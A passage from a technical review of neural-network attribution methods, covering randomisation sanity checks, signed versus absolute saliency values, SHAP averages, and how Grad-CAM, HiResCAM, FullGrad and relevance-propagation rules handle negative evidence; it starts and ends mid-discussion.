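Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) followed with a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports the correlation with and without absolute values. According to the updated abstract of the workshop paper, the longer paper addresses the concerns in the note. When they randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, block by block, the correlation of magnitudes stayed high for integrated gradients and gradient times input. The signed correlation went to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, while guided backpropagation failed it.

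The two sides therefore agreed on the numbers. But Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging maps by eye, because the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still recognisable in its maps after they had randomised several blocks. In an experiment much like the one with random vectors, they also multiplied ImageNet photographs by two different sets of random numbers, and the photograph dominated both products. Multiplying by the input is enough to produce this effect, and shared zeros are unlikely to be the main reason for it here, since few photographs match the baseline at most of their pixels.

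Their strongest evidence that absolute values weren't the whole problem is that two measures of visual similarity also stayed high, and they had computed both on signed maps. One of them, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine the part of its formula that depends on covariance. For two unrelated patches with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, it equals

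$$\frac{C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. This is close to 1 when both patches are nearly flat. Two maps that are dim in the same places can therefore get a high SSIM there, even if their signs elsewhere have nothing in common.

Sundararajan and Taly instead drew the maps with positive and negative contributions in separate channels. In these maps, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly flipped from positive to negative as the randomisation went on, and the strokes broke into disconnected pieces. They conceded that researchers still needed to find out how viewers interpret such differences, and neither side tested this.

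The note established that the signed contributions depend on the learned weights and that much of the reported similarity came from how it was measured. The longer paper established that a recognisable object in a heat map is no evidence that the map reflects the model. Neither result shows that integrated gradients explain a trained model correctly, and Sundararajan and Taly say explicitly that they don't claim this. A correlation that falls to zero is weak evidence of a correct explanation, since a map of random numbers would also give a correlation of zero.

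### Later doubts about the test

Binder and colleagues based their criticism on that last point. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test, but worse in the randomisation test. They attribute this reversal to noisy gradients in deep networks, because noise lowers the similarity between any two maps.

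They also argue that a good explanation should change only partly. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer on top can make the output depend on it, so the patch should stay blank. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's, then by their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing a positive total larger than the stronger group's. Each contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, but its size still depends on the activation, so Binder and colleagues consider the test particularly misleading for absolute scores. They recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

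*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested the role of the input by leaving the multiplication out of integrated gradients. On Inception, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell to almost half. The paper also ran the test on BERT, a language model, summing signed contributions over the coordinates of each word's vector. There the results changed completely with or without the multiplication, which the paper attributes to positive and negative values cancelling in the sum. But text and images probably don't differ as much as this suggests, because the image result was measured with SSIM and the text result with cosine similarity. By rank correlation, the image maps also fell to about zero at the first step, with or without the multiplication.

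The choice of task also affects the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an ImageNet photograph usually has one centred object, which even a random network may pick out. The photograph itself could therefore explain why maps look similar before and after randomisation. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the random network's maps covered both photographs, while the trained network's maps covered only the relevant one. The test therefore no longer separated the two methods on these tasks.

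Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list the use of absolute values among the test's flaws and propose a version that does not compare pairs of maps. It sorts a map's signed values into bins, measures how evenly they spread over the bins (their entropy), and checks whether the entropy rises when every layer of the model is randomised. No attribution method scored best across their datasets and models. However, the measure only partly accounts for sign, because reversing every sign in a map would not change its entropy.

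Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image classifier as a complementary check and cites the known shortcomings. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation" between maps. Readers of such results need to know whether the absolute value applies to the maps or to the correlation, because the input's brightness can keep the score high only if it applies to the maps.

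### Is the sign or the magnitude the better signal?

Two later studies tested the choice directly and made opposite recommendations. *A matter of attitude* splits the gradient map into one map for pixels with positive gradients and one for pixels with negative gradients. It tests the maps on two small-image datasets and several networks by replacing pixels in order of importance, about 10 per cent at a time, and recording how often the network keeps its original prediction. The score is the area under the curve of that frequency against the share of pixels replaced, so a lower score means that the map is better at identifying pixels the prediction depends on.

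When the pixels were replaced with black, the usual magnitude map scored between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the network, and the positive map between 0.11 and 0.37. When they were replaced with white, the magnitude map scored between 0.21 and 0.46 and the negative map between 0.11 and 0.37. Lower scores are better, and the positive and negative maps scored lower than the magnitude map on every network.

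The design favours them, however. Let a pixel have brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 and gradient $g$. To first order, blackening the pixel changes the score by $-gx$ and whitening it changes the score by $g(1-x)$. Blackening pixels with positive gradients should lower the score, and so should whitening pixels with negative ones. The magnitude map mixes both groups, so either colour raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. The result is good evidence that the gradient's sign predicts whether the score rises or falls, even for changes much larger than those for which the gradient is accurate. But it doesn't show that pixels with positive gradients matter more.

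Huang and Liu's Guided AbsoluteGrad averages the absolute gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by a guide based on how much the gradient varies between copies. Pixels in the top 15 per cent for variance get full weight, and the rest are weighted by their variance. Huang and Liu test the method on photographs of objects (ImageNet-S), skin lesions (ISIC) and scenes (Places365).

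Its main score, RCAP, restores the highest-ranked pixels on a blank image and multiplies the class probability by those pixels' share of the map's total. Huang and Liu applied each ingredient separately to five existing methods. The table gives the average result relative to the unmodified methods for ImageNet-S, ISIC and Places365, in that order. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for RCAP and insertion.

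| Change to the gradients | RCAP | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 1.71, 1.00, 2.26 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.89 | 1.05, 1.00, 1.10 |
| Absolute values | 2.00, 0.98, 1.64 | 1.05, 0.98, 1.03 | 1.11, 1.01, 1.12 |
| Variance guide | 2.62, 1.35, 3.20 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.97 | 1.13, 1.00, 1.20 |
| Guide and absolute values | 2.86, 1.35, 3.32 | 0.99, 0.98, 1.01 | 1.15, 1.00, 1.21 |

These numbers don't support a general preference for absolute values. Absolute values beat positive gradients on RCAP for objects but lose for scenes. They are slightly better for insertion and worse for deletion on all three datasets. Most of the gain on RCAP comes from the variance guide, and adding absolute values to it helps only a little.

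The guide also depends on the gradients' signs, which the method's name doesn't indicate. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +1 in every noisy copy, and another's is +1 in half of them and −1 in the rest. Both have an average magnitude of 1. The first pixel's gradient has zero variance, so the guide almost entirely removes that pixel but keeps the second. Huang and Liu intend this because they think gradients at important pixels swing between negative and positive.

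RCAP may also put signed maps at a disadvantage because it needs values between 0 and 1. If a map is rescaled so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, contributions of −3, 0 and +3 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Every irrelevant pixel then adds to the total that the score treats as noise.

### How the picture shows zero

The same rescaling misleads human readers. *A matter of attitude* objects that in a rescaled grey map of signed gradients, pixels with a gradient of zero appear medium grey and look important. If the range is not symmetric around zero, the grey level of zero also shifts. For contributions from −1 to +3, it is a quarter of the way up the grey scale. Dividing by the largest magnitude instead keeps zero in the middle, and a diverging colour scale can then show it as white or transparent.

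Rescaling each map separately also hides the overall size of the contributions. Sundararajan and Taly therefore printed the sum of the contributions under each picture. As they randomised the network, the sums approached zero, but the pictures stayed as bright as before.

Common attribution software differs in which signs it shows by default. In Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the image plotting function shows only positive values unless the user asks for negative, absolute or all values. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the input, and its image function returns only the regions that support the class by default. The SHAP library draws positive image contributions in red and negative ones in blue. A user who accepts the defaults could therefore see evidence against a class in one tool and a blank area in another.

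### Averages over a dataset

To find out which features a model relies on in general, analysts often average the magnitude of each feature's SHAP value over many inputs. For feature $j$ and $N$ inputs, with contributions $\phi_j^{(n)}$, the two possible averages are

$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_j^{(n)}\big|, \qquad S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_j^{(n)} .$$

The SHAP library's bar chart shows $A_j$ by default. Three very different features can have the same value.

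| Contribution of the feature | Signed mean $S_j$ | Mean magnitude $A_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| +2 on every input | 2 | 2 |
| +2 on half the inputs, −2 on the rest | 0 | 2 |
| +20 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2 |

The mean magnitude shows that the second feature matters, which the signed mean doesn't show. But it can't show that the feature helps half the cases and harms the other half. If the cases are loan applicants, an auditor may want to know that. The ratio $|S_j|/A_j$ is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so it distinguishes them. To distinguish the first from the third, the analyst has to look at the individual contributions, because the ratio doesn't separate them.

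The baseline creates a further problem for the signed mean. By completeness, the signed means of all features add up to the model's average output minus the baseline output. SHAP usually measures contributions against the average output over some background data. If the analyst then averages the contributions over the same data, the signed means must add up to zero. In a linear model with independent features, each signed mean is itself zero, because each contribution is a weight times the feature's distance from its own average, and those distances average to zero. A signed mean is therefore informative mainly for a subgroup, or against a baseline that isn't the average of the same data.

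In the linear case, the mean magnitude equals the size of the weight times the feature's average distance from its mean, so it also depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a warning flag adds 10 to a risk score but applies to 1 per cent of patients. It contributes +9.9 for those patients and −0.1 for everyone else, so its mean magnitude is about 0.20. A flag that adds 0.5 but applies to half the patients contributes +0.25 or −0.25, so its mean magnitude is 0.25 and it ranks higher. SHAP's beeswarm plot avoids both losses by drawing a dot for every input, placed by its signed contribution and coloured by the feature's value. The rare flag appears as a few dots far to the right.

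## Rectifying before or after channels are summed: Grad-CAM and its variants

A heat map has one number for each place in the image, so a method that explains a convolutional layer has to add up the layer's channels. Places where evidence for and against a class cancels stay dark if the method removes negative values after adding, but can become bright if it removes them before.

### How Grad-CAM builds its map

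Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to object parts and still record where those parts are. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, and let $y^c$ be the logit of class $c$. The method first averages the gradient over the $Z$ locations of each channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

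This average is the channel's weight. It is positive if stronger activation in that channel would, on average, raise the logit. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up at every location, and rectifies the result:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

For VGG-16, the classifier used in many of these studies, the map has 14 × 14 locations and is then enlarged to the size of the image.

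Some networks average each of the layer's channels over all locations, then apply one linear layer to the averages. In these networks, the values in the unrectified map add up to the logit, apart from the linear layer's constant term, so each value is the signed contribution of one location. An older method, CAM, gives the same map up to scale for these networks by using the linear layer's weights directly. In other networks, the sum only approximates the logit.

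Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they want only the evidence for the class, and they argue that locations with negative values are likely to belong to other categories in the image.

### A dog, a cat and an overlap

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the layer has one channel for dog-like patterns and one for cat-like patterns. The channels' weights are +1 and −1 for the class "dog", and −1 and +1 for the class "cat". Their activations are (4, 0) on the dog, (0, 4) on the cat and (3, 3) where the animals overlap.

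| Treatment | "Dog" map: dog, cat, overlap | "Cat" map: dog, cat, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 4, −4, 0 | −4, 4, 0 |
| Sum, then rectify (Grad-CAM) | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Rectify the weights, then sum | 4, 0, 3 | 0, 4, 3 |
| Absolute weights, then sum | 4, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 6 |

Grad-CAM leaves the overlap dark for both classes, which is correct for the location as a whole if the logit is the sum of the signed map. Rectifying the weights first gives the overlap a value of 3, because it removes the evidence against the class from the sum. Absolute weights make the overlap the brightest place on the map, although it has no net effect. They also make the maps for "dog" and "cat" identical, so a reader couldn't tell which class the map explains.

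### The original ablation

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well several versions of Grad-CAM locate objects in the ILSVRC-15 validation set, a collection of ImageNet photographs. In each map, they kept the pixels above 15 per cent of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected group. The top-1 localisation error is the percentage of images for which either the network's top-ranked class or the box is wrong. VGG-16 gets the class wrong on about 30 per cent of the images, so the error would be about 30 per cent even with perfect maps.

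| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute gradients | 58.19 |
| Gradients from the deconvolution rule | 83.95 |
| Gradients from the guided backpropagation rule | 59.14 |

The methods in the last two rows change how the gradient is propagated from the logit back to the layer, and both block negative values. The guided version slightly lowers the error, but its maps distinguish classes less well.

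Removing the final ReLU adds 15 points to the error. The Grad-CAM paper's explanation is that negative values indicate confusion between several classes in the image, so suppressing them helps. That can't account for much of the difference if, as the paper also notes, most ImageNet images contain only one class.

The way the box is drawn probably matters more. Negative values can't exceed a threshold set at 15 per cent of a positive maximum, so the ReLU should hardly affect which pixels pass. But if software first rescales an unrectified map to run from 0 to 1, contributions of zero can become mid-range values that pass easily, so irrelevant background ends up in the box. The 15-point difference may therefore reflect rescaling more than any harm from the negative values themselves.

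Absolute gradients beat the standard method by about 1.5 points, but Selvaraju and colleagues kept the standard version. They found that maps made with absolute gradients looked a bit worse, and warned that the test doesn't fully measure whether a map distinguishes between classes, because most of the images contain only one class.

### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, moved the rectification inside the calculation of the weights. They wanted to fix a different problem. In their example, three channels have 80 locations each and respond to parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 of them, with a gradient of 1 at those locations and 0 elsewhere. Averaging gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so small parts of the object fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with

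$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$ are meant to give small and large parts equal weight.

Grad-CAM++ performed worse than ordinary Grad-CAM when its ReLU was removed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heat map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed visible, and measured the average percentage drop in the network's confidence. The average drop was 32.43 per cent for Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU and 28.54 per cent for Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did better on 74 per cent of the images. They concluded that positive gradients are critical for judging a channel's importance.

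Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, went further and argued that the ReLU accounts for nearly all of the method's advantage. In the usual implementations, the coefficient is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}},$$

where $S^c$ is the logit. The second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so the coefficient stays close to 1/2. For one sample image it ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, leaving out outliers, and the pattern held across 10,000 images. A constant coefficient disappears when software rescales the map, which leaves Grad-CAM with rectified gradients. It also can't give small object parts extra weight, which was the reason for introducing it.

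When the term is close to −2, the denominator is almost zero and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. The most extreme coefficient in the 10,000 images was about −1.4 million. Lerma and Lucas also criticise the derivation for differentiating an equation as if the coefficients were constants. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

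The methods were compared by multiplying images by their heat maps and averaging the ratios of the resulting class probabilities over 4,219 images. With logit gradients, the average ratio was 1.24 for Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM, 1.16 for Grad-CAM with positive gradients to Grad-CAM, and only 1.06 for Grad-CAM++ to the positive-gradient version. This last ratio fell to 1.01 when the gradients came from the probability instead. Some software uses positive gradients under the name "Grad-CAM", so two programs that offer the same method can rectify at different steps.

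These comparisons may favour maps that leave more of the image visible. In the dog-and-cat example, rectifying the weights shows the overlap at 3/4 of full brightness, while Grad-CAM blacks it out. To address this objection, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM with equal shares of the image covered, and Grad-CAM++ still did at least as well.

### Absolute values inside FullGrad

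The absolute value in FullGrad comes after an exact calculation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from the fact that the output of a ReLU network equals

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_m b_m\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m},$$

where the $b_m$ are the network's biases, the constants that its units add to their weighted inputs. Gradient times input omits the second sum. For the flat function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where gradient times input gives zero, the full formula assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant in front.

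In a convolutional network, the bias terms of each channel form a grid that can be shown as a map. To combine these grids into one map, FullGrad takes the absolute value of each, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it, and adds the results over all channels and layers, together with a similar map for the input. The absolute value removes the signs before the sum, and as the formula is written, the rescaling also makes weak channels as bright as strong ones. The final map therefore doesn't sum to the output, although the original signed values do. Srinivas and Fleuret mention that the positive and negative parts could be shown separately to preserve the signs.

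### Maps for the most and least likely class

Khakzar and colleagues tested how these choices affect class sensitivity. Using VGG-16 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and another for the lowest-scoring class. They summarised each map by the directions of its edges, then calculated the rank correlation between the two summaries. A correlation near 1 means that the method produces nearly the same map for both classes.

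Khakzar and colleagues also used the pointing game on photographs that contain several classes of object. For each class in a photograph, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of that class's map lies on an object of that class. This score mixes class sensitivity with general ability to locate objects, so they added a restricted version that computes only the map for the network's top class and scores that map against every class in the photograph.

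Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat that don't overlap. A perfect method scores 100 per cent in the original game and 50 per cent in the restricted one, because the "dog" map misses the cat. A method that always points at the dog scores 50 per cent in both. The drop from the original to the restricted score shows how much the brightest point depends on the class.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted game (%) |
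|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Grad-CAM with an absolute value inside the sum | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |

A low correlation alone is weak evidence, as in the randomisation test, but Grad-CAM also has the best score in the original pointing game, so its maps differ between classes and tend to point at the right object. The last row is the clearest evidence because it differs from Grad-CAM only by an added absolute value, whereas FullGrad and Grad-CAM++ differ in more than one way. Adding the absolute value raises the correlation from 0.03 to 0.69 and reduces the drop between the games from 25 points to 2.

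The effect is even stronger in earlier layers. With the absolute value, the correlation is 0.94 one block before the last and 0.99 in the first block. These maps show crisp object outlines, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading them as high-resolution explanations, because the outlines hardly depend on the class. The absolute-value maps also barely changed in the parameter-randomisation test.

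### Why the same change helps one test and hurts another

Taking absolute values improved localisation in Selvaraju and colleagues' ablation but reduced class sensitivity in Khakzar and colleagues' tests. Both results make sense given what the photographs contain.

In a photograph of a single dog, most strong activations lie on the dog. Some belong to channels that lower the logit of the correct breed, such as a channel for an ear shape more typical of another breed. Grad-CAM subtracts these activations, which may leave holes in the dog's map. Absolute weights add them instead, which fills the holes and makes the bounding box fit better. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, however, absolute weights also add the cat to the dog's map. A test on single-object images measures the improved fit but cannot detect this error.

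*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog, and maps for the least likely class, an orchid called the yellow lady's slipper. A good map for the orchid shouldn't highlight the animals. The paper criticises Grad-CAM++ and two other variants that rectify before summing for confusing localisation with explanation.

An absolute-value map for the orchid is partly right, because the animals it highlights may well be what makes the orchid unlikely. But it would be a mistake to read the bright regions as evidence for an orchid.

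Tests that explain only the predicted class can miss the effect of where the ReLU is placed, even though the two placements can give very different maps for another class. On ResNet-50, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports an average drop in confidence of 13.84 per cent for Grad-CAM and 14.26 per cent for a variant that rectifies each channel's contribution before summing. Random channel weights gave 67.35 per cent, so the test easily detects a random map but barely distinguishes between the two placements.

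### Signs that the averaging removes

Grad-CAM can also lose signs when it averages gradients, before it sums the channels or applies the ReLU. Suppose a channel has only two locations, both with an activation of 4, and the gradient is +3 at the first and −1 at the second. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM gives both locations a contribution of +4. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives +12 and −4. The second location therefore appears on the Grad-CAM map as evidence for the class, although it lowers the logit.

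Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations location by location, adds the channels, and then rectifies the sum. They prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the values before rectification are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. If the network averages each channel before its linear layer, all gradients within a channel are equal, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map.

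Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which the difference is easy to measure. They trained a version of VGG-16 with some weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows couldn't affect the output. They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. The size of the map in the invisible part, relative to the whole map, was 22.7 per cent for Grad-CAM, 28.8 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and zero for HiResCAM. (They measured size as the square root of the sum of squares.)

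They also prove that, in a simple untrained network with enough channels, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image has some activity, even in the part the network can't use. The ReLU contributes to this. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the signed sums average to zero, and setting the negative sums to zero raises that average.

### Blank maps and negated gradients

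If every signed sum is negative, the final ReLU returns a blank map. With channel weights of −1 and −2, for example, the three locations in the dog-and-cat photograph would get −4, −8 and −9, and the map would show three zeros. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out that a negative average turns the whole channel negative, so the strongest activation gets the most negative value.

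*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found that some of its Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere and excluded those cases from its analysis. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing the positions of highlights, but the resulting score describes only the cases in which Grad-CAM highlighted something.

A map can also be nearly blank because the network is almost certain of a class. The softmax function is then nearly flat, so gradients of the probability are close to zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that explaining the logit instead avoids this. A user can tell the two causes apart by looking at the sums before the ReLU. Large negative values mean that the layer contains evidence against the class, while values close to zero suggest a vanishing gradient. In the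 PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*, a reply to a user with a blank map recommends inspecting the gradients and activations separately, and mentions a setting in the Captum library that controls whether Grad-CAM applies the ReLU.

Selvaraju and colleagues offer a way to see the negative values without giving up the ReLU. They reverse the sign of every gradient and run the method again. Because the sum is linear in the weights, this produces

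$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

which is the negative part of the signed map. For "dog" in the example, it gives 0 on the dog, 4 on the cat and 0 at the overlap. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it highlights should make the model more confident in the class. The overlap is dark in both this map and the standard one, because its evidence cancelled before the ReLU.

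### Recent variants

Researchers still disagree about whether to rectify before or after summing the channels. Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, rectified before summing after Grad-CAM gave apparently random maps for two networks, CAFormer and ConvFormer. They argue that negative values otherwise cancel useful positive ones. They compared the maps with human maps from an online game in which people marked the most informative parts of each image. Rectifying first raised the rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.56 for CAFormer and from −0.04 to 0.71 for ConvFormer.

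These are large gains, but the new version also removes values below a threshold tuned on the same human data. The players also tended to mark only the labelled object, so a map that fills in the object will score well whether or not the filled-in parts support the class.

Both networks use an activation function with a learned offset, so their activations can be negative. When a channel's activation and weight are both negative, its contribution is positive. Rectifying the weight removes this contribution, but rectifying the product keeps it. In ordinary ReLU networks the two operations give the same result.

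*Beyond Softmax* (2025) trains a second output layer that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a weight's sign no longer depends on an arbitrary shift shared by all classes. It then rectifies the weights, setting negative ones to zero, before summing the channels. With Grad-CAM, the share of ImageNet images with the correct class and box rose from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent on VGG-16, but fell by just under one point on both ResNet-50 and Inception V3. Because the method changes both the output layer and where rectification happens, it is unclear from these results which change mattered.

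*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues for rectifying after the sum, but its argument depends on the summed values being Shapley values. HiResCAM's values are Shapley values if the network behaves linearly in the layer's activations and an absent location has activations of zero. For Grad-CAM, the gradients must also be equal within each channel. The paper's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a curvature correction to the gradient and applies the ReLU after the sum.

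*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites the network as two streams of activations whose difference equals the original activation. Its heat-map method, SplitCAM, combines the activations and gradients of both streams as LayerCAM does, but uses no ReLU and so keeps the negative values. LayerCAM is a relative of HiResCAM that rectifies the gradients before multiplying them by the activations.

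## Passing only positive relevance back through the layers

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarse. A method that gives every pixel its own value has to continue back through the earlier layers, and it can discard negative values at each one. Discarding them repeatedly can make the map almost the same for every class, which rectifying a finished map doesn't do.

### Rules for gradients

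Suppose unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$ and then applies ReLU, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. Let $g_j$ be the value that reaches unit $j$ from the layers above. Three methods pass $g_j$ on as follows.

| Method | Value passed down to unit $i$ | What happens to a negative $g_j$ |
|---|---|---|
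| Plain gradient | $\sum_{j:\,z_j>0} w_{ij}\,g_j$ | It passes if unit $j$ was on |
| Deconvolution | $\sum_j w_{ij}\max(0, g_j)$ | It becomes 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $\sum_{j:\,z_j>0} w_{ij}\max(0, g_j)$ | It becomes 0 |

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation keep the negative weights, so multiplying by $w_{ij}$ can create new negative values. The next ReLU in the backward pass removes them, but no ReLU follows the last multiplication, so the final map can still contain negative values.

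Blocking negative values also removes some evidence for the class. Suppose a unit lowers the score, with $g_j = -2$, and a pixel suppresses that unit through a weight of −1. The pixel's gradient is (−1) × (−2) = +2, because weakening the unit raises the score. Guided backpropagation replaces the −2 with 0 before it reaches the pixel, so the pixel's value is 0 instead of +2.

### Rules for relevance

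Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the logit and divides each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units below it. The basic rule divides it in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

A common variant, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the fraction moderate when the contributions nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule treats the positive and negative parts separately:

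$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive part remains. This is the positive-only rule, or z+ rule, which deep Taylor decomposition uses after ReLU layers. The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but gives positive weights a boost:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j .$$

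At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

The features A, B and C from the four-feature example contribute +3, −3 and +1 to a score of 1. If that score is a unit with a relevance of 1, the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
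| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 1.875 | −1.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

All five rows have the correct total. Sarpong and Commey point out that conserving relevance at every layer implies completeness for the whole network.

The positive-only rule removes negative contributions but still passes negative relevance back. If the unit's relevance were −1, A would get −0.75 and C would get −0.25. A class with a negative logit can therefore produce the same map as a class with a positive logit, but with all the signs reversed.

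### Why later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why positive-only maps hardly depend on the class. They write each backward step as a matrix. Column $j$ contains the shares of unit $j$'s relevance that go to the units below, so under the positive-only rule every entry is zero or positive and every column sums to 1. Passing relevance back through the network means multiplying by one such matrix per layer.

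Their theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, where the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of such a sequence approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$:

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ Z_3^+ \cdots \;\to\; c\,d^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance $v$ gives $c\,(d^\top v)$. Because $d^\top v$ is a single number, the starting relevance can change only the scale and sign of the map. The pattern $c$ comes mainly from the layers nearest the input, which respond to edges and textures. The layers nearest the output, which separate one class from another, can only rescale it.

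Two units per layer are enough to show this. Let the positive matrix have columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and let the signed matrix have columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.6, 1.6). Each column sums to 1. Class 1 starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class 2 starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | Positive, class 1 | Positive, class 2 | Signed, class 1 | Signed, class 2 |
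|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.6, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (2.55, −1.55) | (−1.86, 2.86) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | (4.755, −3.755) | (−4.506, 5.506) |

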